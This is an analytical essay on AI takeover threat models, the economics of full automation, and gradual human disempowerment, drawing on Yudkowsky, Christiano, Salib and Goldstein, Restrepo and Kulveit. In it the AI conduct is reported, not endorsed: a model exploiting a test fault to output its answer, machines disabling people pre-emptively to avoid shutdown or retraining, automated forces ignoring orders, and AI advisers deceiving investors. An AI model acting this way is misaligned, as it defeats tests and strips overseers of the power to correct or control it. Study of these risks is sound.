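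He also thinks that training on hard problems produces persistence. When OpenAI tested its model o1 in 2024, one task asked it to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault that gave it control of the test machinery, then started the program itself with a command that made it output the answer. OpenAI trains models to keep looking for ways round obstacles because customers will pay for that persistence.

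A persistent worker can still have limited ambitions, though, as a determined plumber goes home when the leak is fixed. Yudkowsky therefore argues, more speculatively, that if training gives a machine a hundred preferences, at least one is likely to be insatiable, so the machine would always have a use for a little more energy. Even a lazy machine might not be safer, because its easiest option could be to build a hard-working machine to serve it.

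*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* disputes the idea that a single goal governs a mind. In living things, many values keep one another in balance, and none governs all the rest. A language model gets most of its values from the writing of people, who have mixed values. The paper argues that having many values makes an intelligence more adaptable, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

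A machine that valued quiet, beauty or variety might well choose not to consume a star. But unless it also valued people, its restraint might not help them. For example, it could preserve Saturn's rings but dismantle the Earth for materials.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

If sparing people takes so little of a machine's resources, the machine wouldn't have to care about them much to do it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in exchanges with Soares in 2023, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made a similar one. A machine with complete control of the Sun would leave us our sunlight if it valued our survival at more than one part in 2.2 billion of everything it had. Machines that learn from people and have a complicated mixture of motives might easily pick up that much concern.

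Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines with states. A state can want power without destroying every competitor, partly because it may care at least a little about the welfare of people in other countries. But states must also consider allies, voters and treaties, and they have sometimes wiped out weaker peoples anyway, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring.

Soares replied that slight concern would have to be the right kind. A machine might care a little about something resembling people, and satisfy that preference with creatures whose existence we wouldn't consider a good future for ourselves. Human affection for dogs is a small precedent, since people have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

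The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much a machine would give up by leaving people some sunlight. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but says that what matters is almost entirely whether he would want to. Christiano and Greenblatt think a machine is likely to care about people at least a little. A machine that cares even slightly is not indifferent, so their argument gives no reason to expect mercy from an indifferent one, but it does suggest that complete indifference might be rare. How plausible this is depends on whether training gives machines a jumble of half-human motives or final preferences that have almost nothing to do with people.

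### The cost of waiting at the start

A machine could lose a great deal by leaving the Earth alone at the start, although it would give up very little by leaving it alone for good. The first superintelligence would have only the mines, factories and power stations that people had already built on Earth, with no collectors yet around the Sun, and people could still interfere.

A patient machine with no rivals would lose little from delay alone. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a machine that waited a year before collecting its light would lose about one part in five billion of that light. It could wait more than two years before losing as much as it would by leaving the Earth its sunlight for ever. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime, but that loss would also be small compared with everything that remained.

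A machine with rivals would have more reason not to pause. Hanson told Ghose that a machine economy might double every month. At that rate, a machine that paused for a year would end up about 4,000 times smaller than a competitor that kept doubling, and might never get another chance at the Sun.

People would also be a risk. Suppose that leaving them free during the pause gave them a 1% chance of stopping the machine for good. If the machine expected to use nearly all the Sun's output, that risk would be equivalent to losing about 22 million times the Earth's share of sunlight. A machine that cared enough about people to give up that share might therefore still care far too little to leave them free.

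A machine with slight concern for people may not need to kill them. It could take away their weapons and computers, or keep a small population somewhere safe while it built its factories. Such a machine might prevent extinction and still let billions die. Greenblatt similarly distinguishes killing many people in a takeover from killing everyone. The gentler options depend on how far ahead the machine is. With an overwhelming advantage, it could disarm people carefully, but if it were only slightly stronger, that might be too risky.

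### Why both sides might strike first

A war like the one Ghose described, in which robots compete with people for dominance, is most likely when a machine is only slightly stronger than people. Such a war could start even if neither side wanted dominance, because each might attack out of fear of the other.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyse the problem as a game between people and capable machines whose goals differ from human goals. People have a reason to switch the machines off or retrain them. The machines can foresee this, which gives them a reason to disable people first, and people can foresee that too.

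An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Suppose that people and machines each hold half of a world worth 100. A surprise attack gives the attacker everything that survives, which is worth 60, and leaves the other side with nothing. If both attack at once, they do more damage and end up with 20 each.

| | People hold back | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Machines hold back | 50 each | Machines 0, people 60 |
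| Machines attack | Machines 60, people 0 | 20 each |

The machines do better by attacking whatever people do. They get 60 instead of 50 if people hold back, and 20 instead of nothing if people attack. The same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 20, although both would prefer peace, which would give them 50 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Changes in the balance of power would make matters worse. If machines were improving quickly, people would do better to fight this year than next year. The machines would prefer to wait, but might attack early simply because they knew people had a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues describe several similar dangers in relations between states. States cannot count an opponent's AI capabilities as they can its missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A secret cyberattack may have crippled one of them without its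 knowledge. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make states quick to fire in a crisis.

Each of these dangers might be worse between people and machines. A machine could hide copies of itself, and people would find it very hard to tell whether its promise of peace was sincere. But developers can inspect a machine's inner workings in a way that no government can inspect a foreign president's brain. If this became reliable, it could remove some of the uncertainty, though it would also make the machine easier to attack.

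### How rights might keep the peace

To protect people, Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable machines legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A machine with these rights could sell its work and keep the proceeds, and people could buy what it made. A war would end this trade, so each side would have something to lose by starting one.

They don't think just promising to leave machines alone would be enough. People would still be tempted to break the promise, the machines would know it, and neither side would gain anything further by keeping the peace. Trade differs because it benefits both sides repeatedly. One side might gain more from a single attack than from a year of trade, but not necessarily more than from decades of it.

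Suppose that future trade is worth 15 to each side. Peace then gives them 65 each, which is more than the 60 from a surprise attack. A side that expects the other to hold back should now hold back too. But if it expects an attack, it should still attack, because it would get nothing by holding back instead of 20. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if a side is at least 80% sure that the other will too. Rights would make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and both sides would still need ways to show that they could be trusted.

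Legal rights for machines would also have to be credible. A machine has little reason to rely on a contract if a government can cancel it whenever the public grows nervous. Likewise, people can rely on a court judgment against a machine only if the police, or other machines, are strong enough to enforce it. Granting such rights probably works best while people and machines are roughly equal in power.

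The bigger difficulty is that people may eventually have little to sell. In the example, the machines prefer peace only if trade is worth more than 10 to them. If they learned to do everything that people do at lower cost, the value of trade could fall to 5, and they would again gain more by attacking. War would probably be getting less destructive at the same time. If the machines could win without damaging anything, an attack would bring them the full 100, and trade would have to be worth more than 50 to keep the peace. Comparative advantage may ensure that trade still brings some gain, but not that this gain exceeds what the machines could get by taking people's land.

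Hanson has long offered a different reason for hope, which is that machines might need property law to deal with one another and so be reluctant to weaken it by robbing people. Working people, similarly, could vote to seize the savings of the retired, but they rarely try, because they rely on the same laws to protect their own property. This could protect people long after their work had lost its value, unless the machines could agree on a rule that left people out. Yudkowsky's example of the European settlers in America suggests they might, since the settlers had elaborate property laws among themselves and still took the land of the people they found there.

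## An economy that no longer needs human work

People's work could lose its value without any machine intending it, and long before machines were strong enough to rob people. Hibbard, who gave Live Science the example of the truck drivers, called the financial incentives behind such losses a very difficult problem, "possibly an unsolvable problem".

Suppose a haulage firm pays a driver $400 for a trip that a self-driving system could do for $250, and the best other work she could find would pay $200. Replacing her saves the firm $150 and costs her $200, so together they end up $50 worse off. The firm still has reason to replace her, because her loss doesn't appear in its accounts and even a kind owner has to worry about cheaper rivals. Giving the self-driving system better values wouldn't get her job back, because these pressures act on the firm.

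This driver can at least find other work. The prospect is worse if machines can do the other work too.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to wages if machines could do every valuable kind of work. He assumes that for each kind of work, some finite amount of computing power, or "compute", can replace a person. For physical jobs, this includes the energy the machines use. The amount might be enormous for some jobs, such as therapy, where a machine would have to make up for its lack of a human touch. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

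Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. If the amount of such work stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its price would rise without limit. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. This may include hospitality and crafts, and he suggests it may also include academic economics.

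In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If they did only half of the kinds and left the rest to people, the machines' half would keep growing while the human half stayed the same size and limited the whole economy. Moving some compute to the human half would then raise total output. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

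Automating the bottlenecks changes how compute and human work combine. Before AGI, each makes the other more valuable, as when a better computer lets an engineer design more bridges. Afterwards they simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

*output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all the workers)*

where A is the output that one unit of compute produces. A worker contributes what she saves in compute, and a competitive market pays her exactly that:

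*wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker*

Imagine 100 workers, each of whom 10 units of compute could replace, and let each unit produce $1 of output a day.

| Compute | Compute needed to replace the workers | Daily output | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $10 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $10 | 1% |

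In such an economy, output could grow fiftyfold while wages stayed the same. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would approach zero because the rest of the economy would grow faster than their pay. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total. The estimate for computers is extremely speculative, but the labour share would be tiny long before they came close to it.

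This limit also applies to wages for supplementary work. People who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise firms would automate the work. Their jobs may last indefinitely, but their wages won't grow with the economy.

### Whether wages would actually fall

Workers can still earn a good income from a shrinking share of a growing economy, and Restrepo argues that as a group they would gain. A few of them could move to a zone without AGI, work exactly as people did before it existed, and produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they earned outside, moving would raise total output, and in an efficient economy they would already have moved. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high, on average, as they were before AGI.

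The guarantee applies only to the total, so workers in particular occupations can still lose. It also depends on people and compute being the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI needs farmland and fuel, and would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in that case, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents combined would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But people who own no land or other scarce resources would receive none of those rents, and their incomes could still fall.

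In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would benefit. Restrepo starts his comparison from an economy with no automation at all, but workers today already use machines that raise their pay. Full automation could therefore cut wages from today's level and still leave them no lower than in an economy without automation. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

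They also question the model's account of production, which implies that doubling compute and labour doubles output. Growth may run into shortages of things like rare earth minerals, which neither compute nor labour can readily produce. And some services are valuable because a person provides them. Spectators care about an athlete's struggle, for example, so compute can't fully replace it. Mineral shortages could make matters worse for workers, while demand for human services gives some of them a way to keep earning.

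Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms developed between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more training compute would have. But algorithms also have theoretical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That period would be considerably shorter if the cost of these tasks fell at least fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does for a given AI task.

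### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine and a woman can each write reports or answer customer calls.

| | Reports in an hour | Calls in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to answer one call, it could write ten reports, while she could write only half a report in the time a call takes her. Suppose she answers two calls for the machine's owner in exchange for five reports per call. She gets ten reports for an hour in which she could have written one. The owner gives up ten reports, but would have lost twenty if the machine had answered the calls. Both gain, and they would still gain if the machine became ten times faster at everything.

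The principle ensures that she has something to sell, but not that she can live on the proceeds. Her two calls save the owner twelve minutes of machine time. If machine time costs $50 an hour, her hour is worth at most $10 to him. If it falls to $1, her hour is worth at most 20 cents, although her comparative advantage is unchanged. She could then earn no more than $2 in a ten-hour day. If a day's food costs $5, she can't afford enough to eat, even though the trade benefits both sides. If the cost of machine time fell fourfold each year, it would drop from $50 to $1 in less than three years.

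Cheap machines would also lower the labor cost of food, but producing food takes land and water too, and these can stay expensive if they are in demand in the machine economy. A person could grow her own food and ignore the machines, as in Restrepo's zone, but only if she had somewhere to grow it.

Restrepo explains why trade with machines wouldn't leave people with a protected speciality. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it may produce both of the goods they trade, and its costs then set the prices. With enough machines answering calls, the price of answering a call would equal what it costs a machine to do it, however much effort it takes a person.

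### What happened to the horses

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced on farms. A horse could pull a plough as well as ever, and its work was still worth something, but a farmer would keep it only if that work was worth more than the cost of its feed and stable. When it no longer was, farmers bred fewer horses. The analogy is apt because a person's wage can likewise be above zero but too low to live on.

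The comparison with horses works less well as a prediction, because people can own property and vote. They also decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas farmers decided how many horses to breed. And people are customers as well as workers, so they can choose to pay for human company even when a machine is cheaper. But someone without savings, in a country whose government can't or won't help, is closer to the horse's position than the average person is.

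### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how wages change as the economy approaches full automation. It divides work into very small tasks, and machines first take over those that need the least compute. Automation makes the economy more productive, which tends to raise wages, but it also leaves more people competing for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. As long as some tasks still need people, investment in machines pushes wages back up by making human work relatively scarce. The paper therefore describes a race between automation and capital accumulation, and it simulates four versions of that race.

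| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Gradual, with some tasks always left | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

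In the AGI scenarios, output grows up to about ten times as fast as usual, so wages collapse during a boom. Wages can also collapse while people still have essential work to do if automation advances faster than investment, as the early burst shows.

A collapse in wages is compatible with Restrepo's claim that workers gain. In Korinek and Suh's basic equations, a worker in a fully automated economy earns exactly what she would earn with the same technical knowledge and no machines. In Restrepo's argument, wages can't fall below this level. She earns more before full automation because some tasks still require human work, and wages collapse when she loses that premium. The level they fall to may be very low, since people without machines don't produce much.

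The outcome depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think the finite capacity of the brain is a reason to expect one. Societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and with enough of these "nostalgic jobs" wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but would sacrifice a growing amount of output.

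Workers wouldn't all lose at once. Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group of people with skills that are hard to automate could earn more and more while the majority lost out. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if compute is the constraint, because firms will then automate each job gradually, and an abrupt one if algorithms are the constraint. In the abrupt case, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do will earn large premiums, which will vanish once machines can do the last of those tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares these premiums to pay in American construction, where workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other sites. But a building boom can produce such a premium without any automation.

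### Living on capital or transfers

Someone who earns nothing can still live on what she owns or on what the state gives her. The sums needn't be large compared with the economy. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, compute earns $99,000 a day. A 5% tax on that would raise $4,950, or $49.50 for each of the 100 workers, nearly five times their wage. The more the machines produce, the lower the tax rate that would support everybody. If people went hungry in such an economy, it would be because nobody had arranged for them to share in its output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

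Wider ownership is an alternative to taxation. Lichtenberg reports a warning by Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that AI could concentrate wealth even further in the United States, where the richest 1% of households already own more than the bottom 90%. Fink says about 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in the capital markets, and he would like them to have more ways to invest. BlackRock would presumably benefit from this. A more serious difficulty is that most people buy shares with savings from their wages, so they would have to buy them before their wages collapsed.

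Taxation avoids that difficulty, but a government can tax only the machines and owners within its reach, so a country with millions of drivers and no data centres might have little to tax. Thompson and colleagues add that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI firms overwhelming political power. Property and transfers can therefore replace wages only if the people who rely on them can still get governments to protect that income. Threatening to strike would give them little leverage in the AGI economy Restrepo describes. He observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in his AGI economy "we would not be missed".

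### Young workers since ChatGPT

The labour market of 2026 is nowhere near the end state of these models. The best evidence of an early effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records from the company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The paper ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

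Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

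Two details suggest that AI played a part. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and didn't appear in the same way where they use it to help them work. Young workers also fared worst in the states that use Claude most. However, base pay hardly diverged between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. If the price of compute had begun to cap wages, as in Restrepo's model, the effect should eventually appear in pay, although the data exclude bonuses and share options.

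Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They put the relative decline for young workers at about 18 percentage points when they compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates or that AI is replacing what universities teach. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a national survey, where it was not clearly different from zero.

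Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues and are harder to supervise from a distance, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to remote work (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one may pick up the effect of the other. Taken separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, when occupations well above average on that measure were compared with those well below. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same analysis,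 the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from chance.

The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. OPB also describes a New York Fed analysis that linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

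Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. When they allowed for remote work, their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15, and when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to Lambert and Schindler's use of online CVs and job advertisements instead of payroll data. They accept that exposed occupations were losing ground before ChatGPT, but say that by November 2022 this had only cancelled out a pandemic boom. The later decline went well beyond that, so the end of a temporary boom can't explain it, though a lasting change such as remote work might.

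Recent graduates are also still finding jobs in large numbers. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts their unemployment rate at a little over 5%. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. It takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause, because those without degrees are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. AI has plausibly reduced the hiring of beginners in some kinds of office work, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of remote work. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't rule out a larger effect from the more capable systems of 2026.

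None of these studies covers truck drivers, whom Hibbard expected to be among the victims. In 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, but it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. One route in Texas doesn't threaten millions of jobs, but slow progress wouldn't guarantee that drivers' pay falls gradually. If algorithms are holding driverless trucks back, Restrepo's model suggests that pay could stay high until machines can do the last part of the job, and then drop suddenly to what the machines cost.

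## Governments and institutions that no longer depend on people

People who live on dividends or state payments need a government that keeps protecting that income once they are no longer useful to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments might stop doing so, and that the economy and culture could gradually stop serving people at the same time. They argue that this could happen without machines rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

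### The argument from need

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People partly achieve this deliberately, by voting, striking, suing and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions can't run without people. A café sells coffee to people with money, most of whom have it because somebody needs their work. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Every society so far has needed people in these ways, so nobody has seen how institutions behave when they don't need people.

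AI could remove institutions' need for people. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from their output, and machines may also patrol the streets, draft laws and write songs. People's deliberate control over institutions would then weaken too. A strike can't hurt an employer who no longer relies on the strikers, and a boycott achieves little when people buy only a small share of what firms sell. This could happen even if hardly anyone wants it. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country with human generals may fear a neighbour whose machines react faster. Even the expectation of automation can hasten it, since few people will spend ten years training for work they think a machine will soon do.

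Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed living people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. If machines can invent and spread a belief by themselves, it doesn't face that limit. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could take on the role after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it may have lasted partly because language models reproduce it easily.

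Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can damage one another as well as correct one another's failures. A healthy government might correct a failing economy, and voters might correct a failing government, but tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to sway both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also shift it to another. If a state taxes machines and pays everyone an income, people stay fed, but they rely for money on a state that no longer depends on them.

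In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich but have less and less influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the states they live in. In the harsher version, people can't afford land, energy or food, much as in the farmland scenario.

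### Measured goals and ignored orders

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had told a similar story. Whole institutions go wrong as the care agency did when it counted visits, because machine learning makes them much better at pursuing what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes. At first people correct the measures. As society grows more complex, they need machines to work out the corrections, and those machines pursue measurable goals too. Police forces come to suppress complaints, and investors can't influence the companies they hold shares in because their advisers deceive them. People do get richer, so experts disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong.

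Christiano also worries about systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so gets them more. He imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Their attempts to regain control may fail for the same reason.

Better alignment might prevent the outcome in Christiano's story, where machines don't do what people intended. But the neglect that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from incentives, so it could remain even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

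### Whether competition selects for disregard

Competition might also change the machines themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection requires only variation, some resemblance between generations and different rates of copying, so it can happen without genes. AI agents could easily meet these conditions, since firms will adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones and copy whichever do best. Selfish behaviour could then spread even if no agent had selfish intentions. Lions that kill a rival's cubs, for example, leave more offspring, so the behaviour spreads without any lion planning it.

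Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The agents that may break the law have more options and will sometimes make more money. If they start as 1% of all agents, and firms copy them 10% more often than the rest in each generation, they will be the majority after 49 generations, which could be a short time for software. But if inspectors removed a tenth of the rule-breaking agents in each generation, their share would slowly shrink, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. Hendrycks includes regulation among the remedies.

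In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that evolution among machines would be so blind. Boudry grants, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in nature. But people decide which AI systems to copy, and they can favour obedience and gentleness, as breeders do with domestic animals. This is a good reply to the claim that machines would inevitably turn on their owners, but it is less reassuring for everybody else. Breeders have also produced guard dogs, which are gentle with the family and dangerous to strangers. Firms that select for profit may likewise get agents that serve them faithfully and ignore the public.

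### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues' central premise is that governments serve people because they need them. This can be partly tested, because some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

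AI could put many more governments in a similar position. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

*largest labour-tax revenue ÷ national income = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)*

Here ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, for illustration, the government could raise at most about 46% of national income if workers earned 60% of it, just under 10% if they earned 10%, and about 1% if they earned 1%.

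The monarchies of the Persian Gulf only partly support the premise. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax on their wages and have little say in who governs them, but their governments still give them schools, health care and often a job. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in both countries and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, so being needed is not enough to make a state serve people.

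Rulers may look after citizens because of kinship, religion or the fear of revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced large new spending on wages, jobs and housing. A reliable machine army might remove the fear of revolt by making crowds and coups much less dangerous to a ruler. The Gulf states suggest that people whose work nobody needs can live comfortably without political power. But no oil state has ever had such an army, so their example doesn't show that the comfort would last once rulers were safe from revolts and coups.

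Oil only partly explains these governments. The Saudi monarchy is older than the country's oil industry, and Venezuela held competitive elections for about forty years while it depended on oil revenue, before its government turned authoritarian.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that easy money corrupts governments. It had been a democracy for more than half a century before it found a large oil field in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund, and a rule limits how much the government spends from it. Easy money evidently doesn't have to corrupt a state whose institutions were strong before the money arrived, which is a reason to settle who will own and tax the machines while voters still have influence. But Norway's government also depends on its citizens, who do the country's work, pay high taxes and staff the courts and army. Its example therefore doesn't show whether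 a government would serve citizens it didn't need at all.

Irwin and colleagues want countries to tax AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. They propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill by. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would pay 10 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens in a service sold to final consumers. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without data centres would benefit too. The tax could replace much of the lost revenue, but it would do less to restore the state's dependence on its citizens. A government gains from such a tax when people spend their own money, but if it gave them the money, it would get back only 10 cents of each dollar they spent.

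### Pensioners, children and disabled people

States also spend a great deal on people who don't work. Pensioners receive money and medical care long after they retire, but most of them can vote, and younger workers expect to be old one day. Their treatment shows that people can keep their influence after they stop working. That influence would continue in a society without work if elections still decided what the government did.

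Children can't vote or strike, but their parents can, and governments have wanted children as future workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues regard this demand as one reason for universal schooling. If nobody needed future workers, parents would still want good schools and could vote for them, but a government that ignored voters would have lost one of its own reasons to provide them.

People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test of whether states will support people they don't need, because many of them will never work. Rich democracies now support them at considerable expense and for little economic return, which is good evidence that a state can act out of concern for others. But Nazi Germany murdered at least 200,000 disabled people, whom its propaganda described as a burden. In 1941 it officially halted the main gassing programme, partly because of public protest,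 though it went on killing by other means. The regime cared about the protest because it needed the public's support in wartime.

In each of these groups, people whose work nobody needs have been protected by others who were needed for their work. A fully automated society would have no such protectors. It could still have kind voters and officials, and their kindness would be enough if they remained in control. It is therefore more defensible to say that states serve people who can influence whoever is in charge than to say that states serve only those they need. Being needed has been one of the most reliable sources of that influence.

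### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence tends to cause further losses, with very little to counteract them. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

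Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, a widespread belief that machines are about to take over could cause a political upheaval well before any machine was able to. He calls this a "social singularity". It could prevent the predicted disempowerment if alarmed voters restricted AI in time.

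Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". Some people resist whatever seems to limit their freedom, while others grow attached to machines that comfort them or have jobs that depend on the AI industry. Countries would probably diverge as well, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls the technology and what people say about it, and the United States has regulated AI more lightly. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose influence worldwide, so they need to explain why all of these countries would reach the same outcome.

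Their best answer is that countries compete, and those that hold back may become poorer and weaker than those that don't. Christiano also expects states that slow down to fall behind. That is plausible for countries that compete closely, though a country might accept being somewhat poorer if nobody was threatening to invade it.

Jedlička makes a smooth, quiet decline look less likely, but he doesn't show that resistance would work. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Hollywood's writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, but people whose work nobody needs can't usefully strike. They can still protest, though Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to make that less effective too. Resistance is therefore most promising early on, while employers and governments still rely on people. Jedlička adds that a failed revolt might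 entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

### Advisers, laws and votes

AI might help people resist. In the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a long, slow drift would be unstable, because people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to undo manipulation and build better aligned AI. If they had already lost the power to do this, he argued, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted that the period of drift might look brief to an onlooker, and said that in his median outcome people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

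Honest advisers would help more where people are mistaken about what is happening than where they understand it and go along anyway. The owner of a haulage firm might learn from her adviser that automation is slowly weakening everybody's influence, but she would still lose business if she alone refused to automate. Her adviser could try to negotiate an agreement that also bound her rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates and bargaining tools among their possible remedies. But her rivals would have advisers too, and a faithful adviser might help its client find a way out of the agreement.

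Elections and courts continue to exist in the gradual scenario. Politicians ask machines which laws to pass and how to write them, and the laws become so complicated that citizens need other machines to challenge them. A vote still has value after the voter stops working, provided that whoever carries out the government's orders respects the result. A president who loses an election and won't leave needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Automated forces might obey whoever controlled their software.

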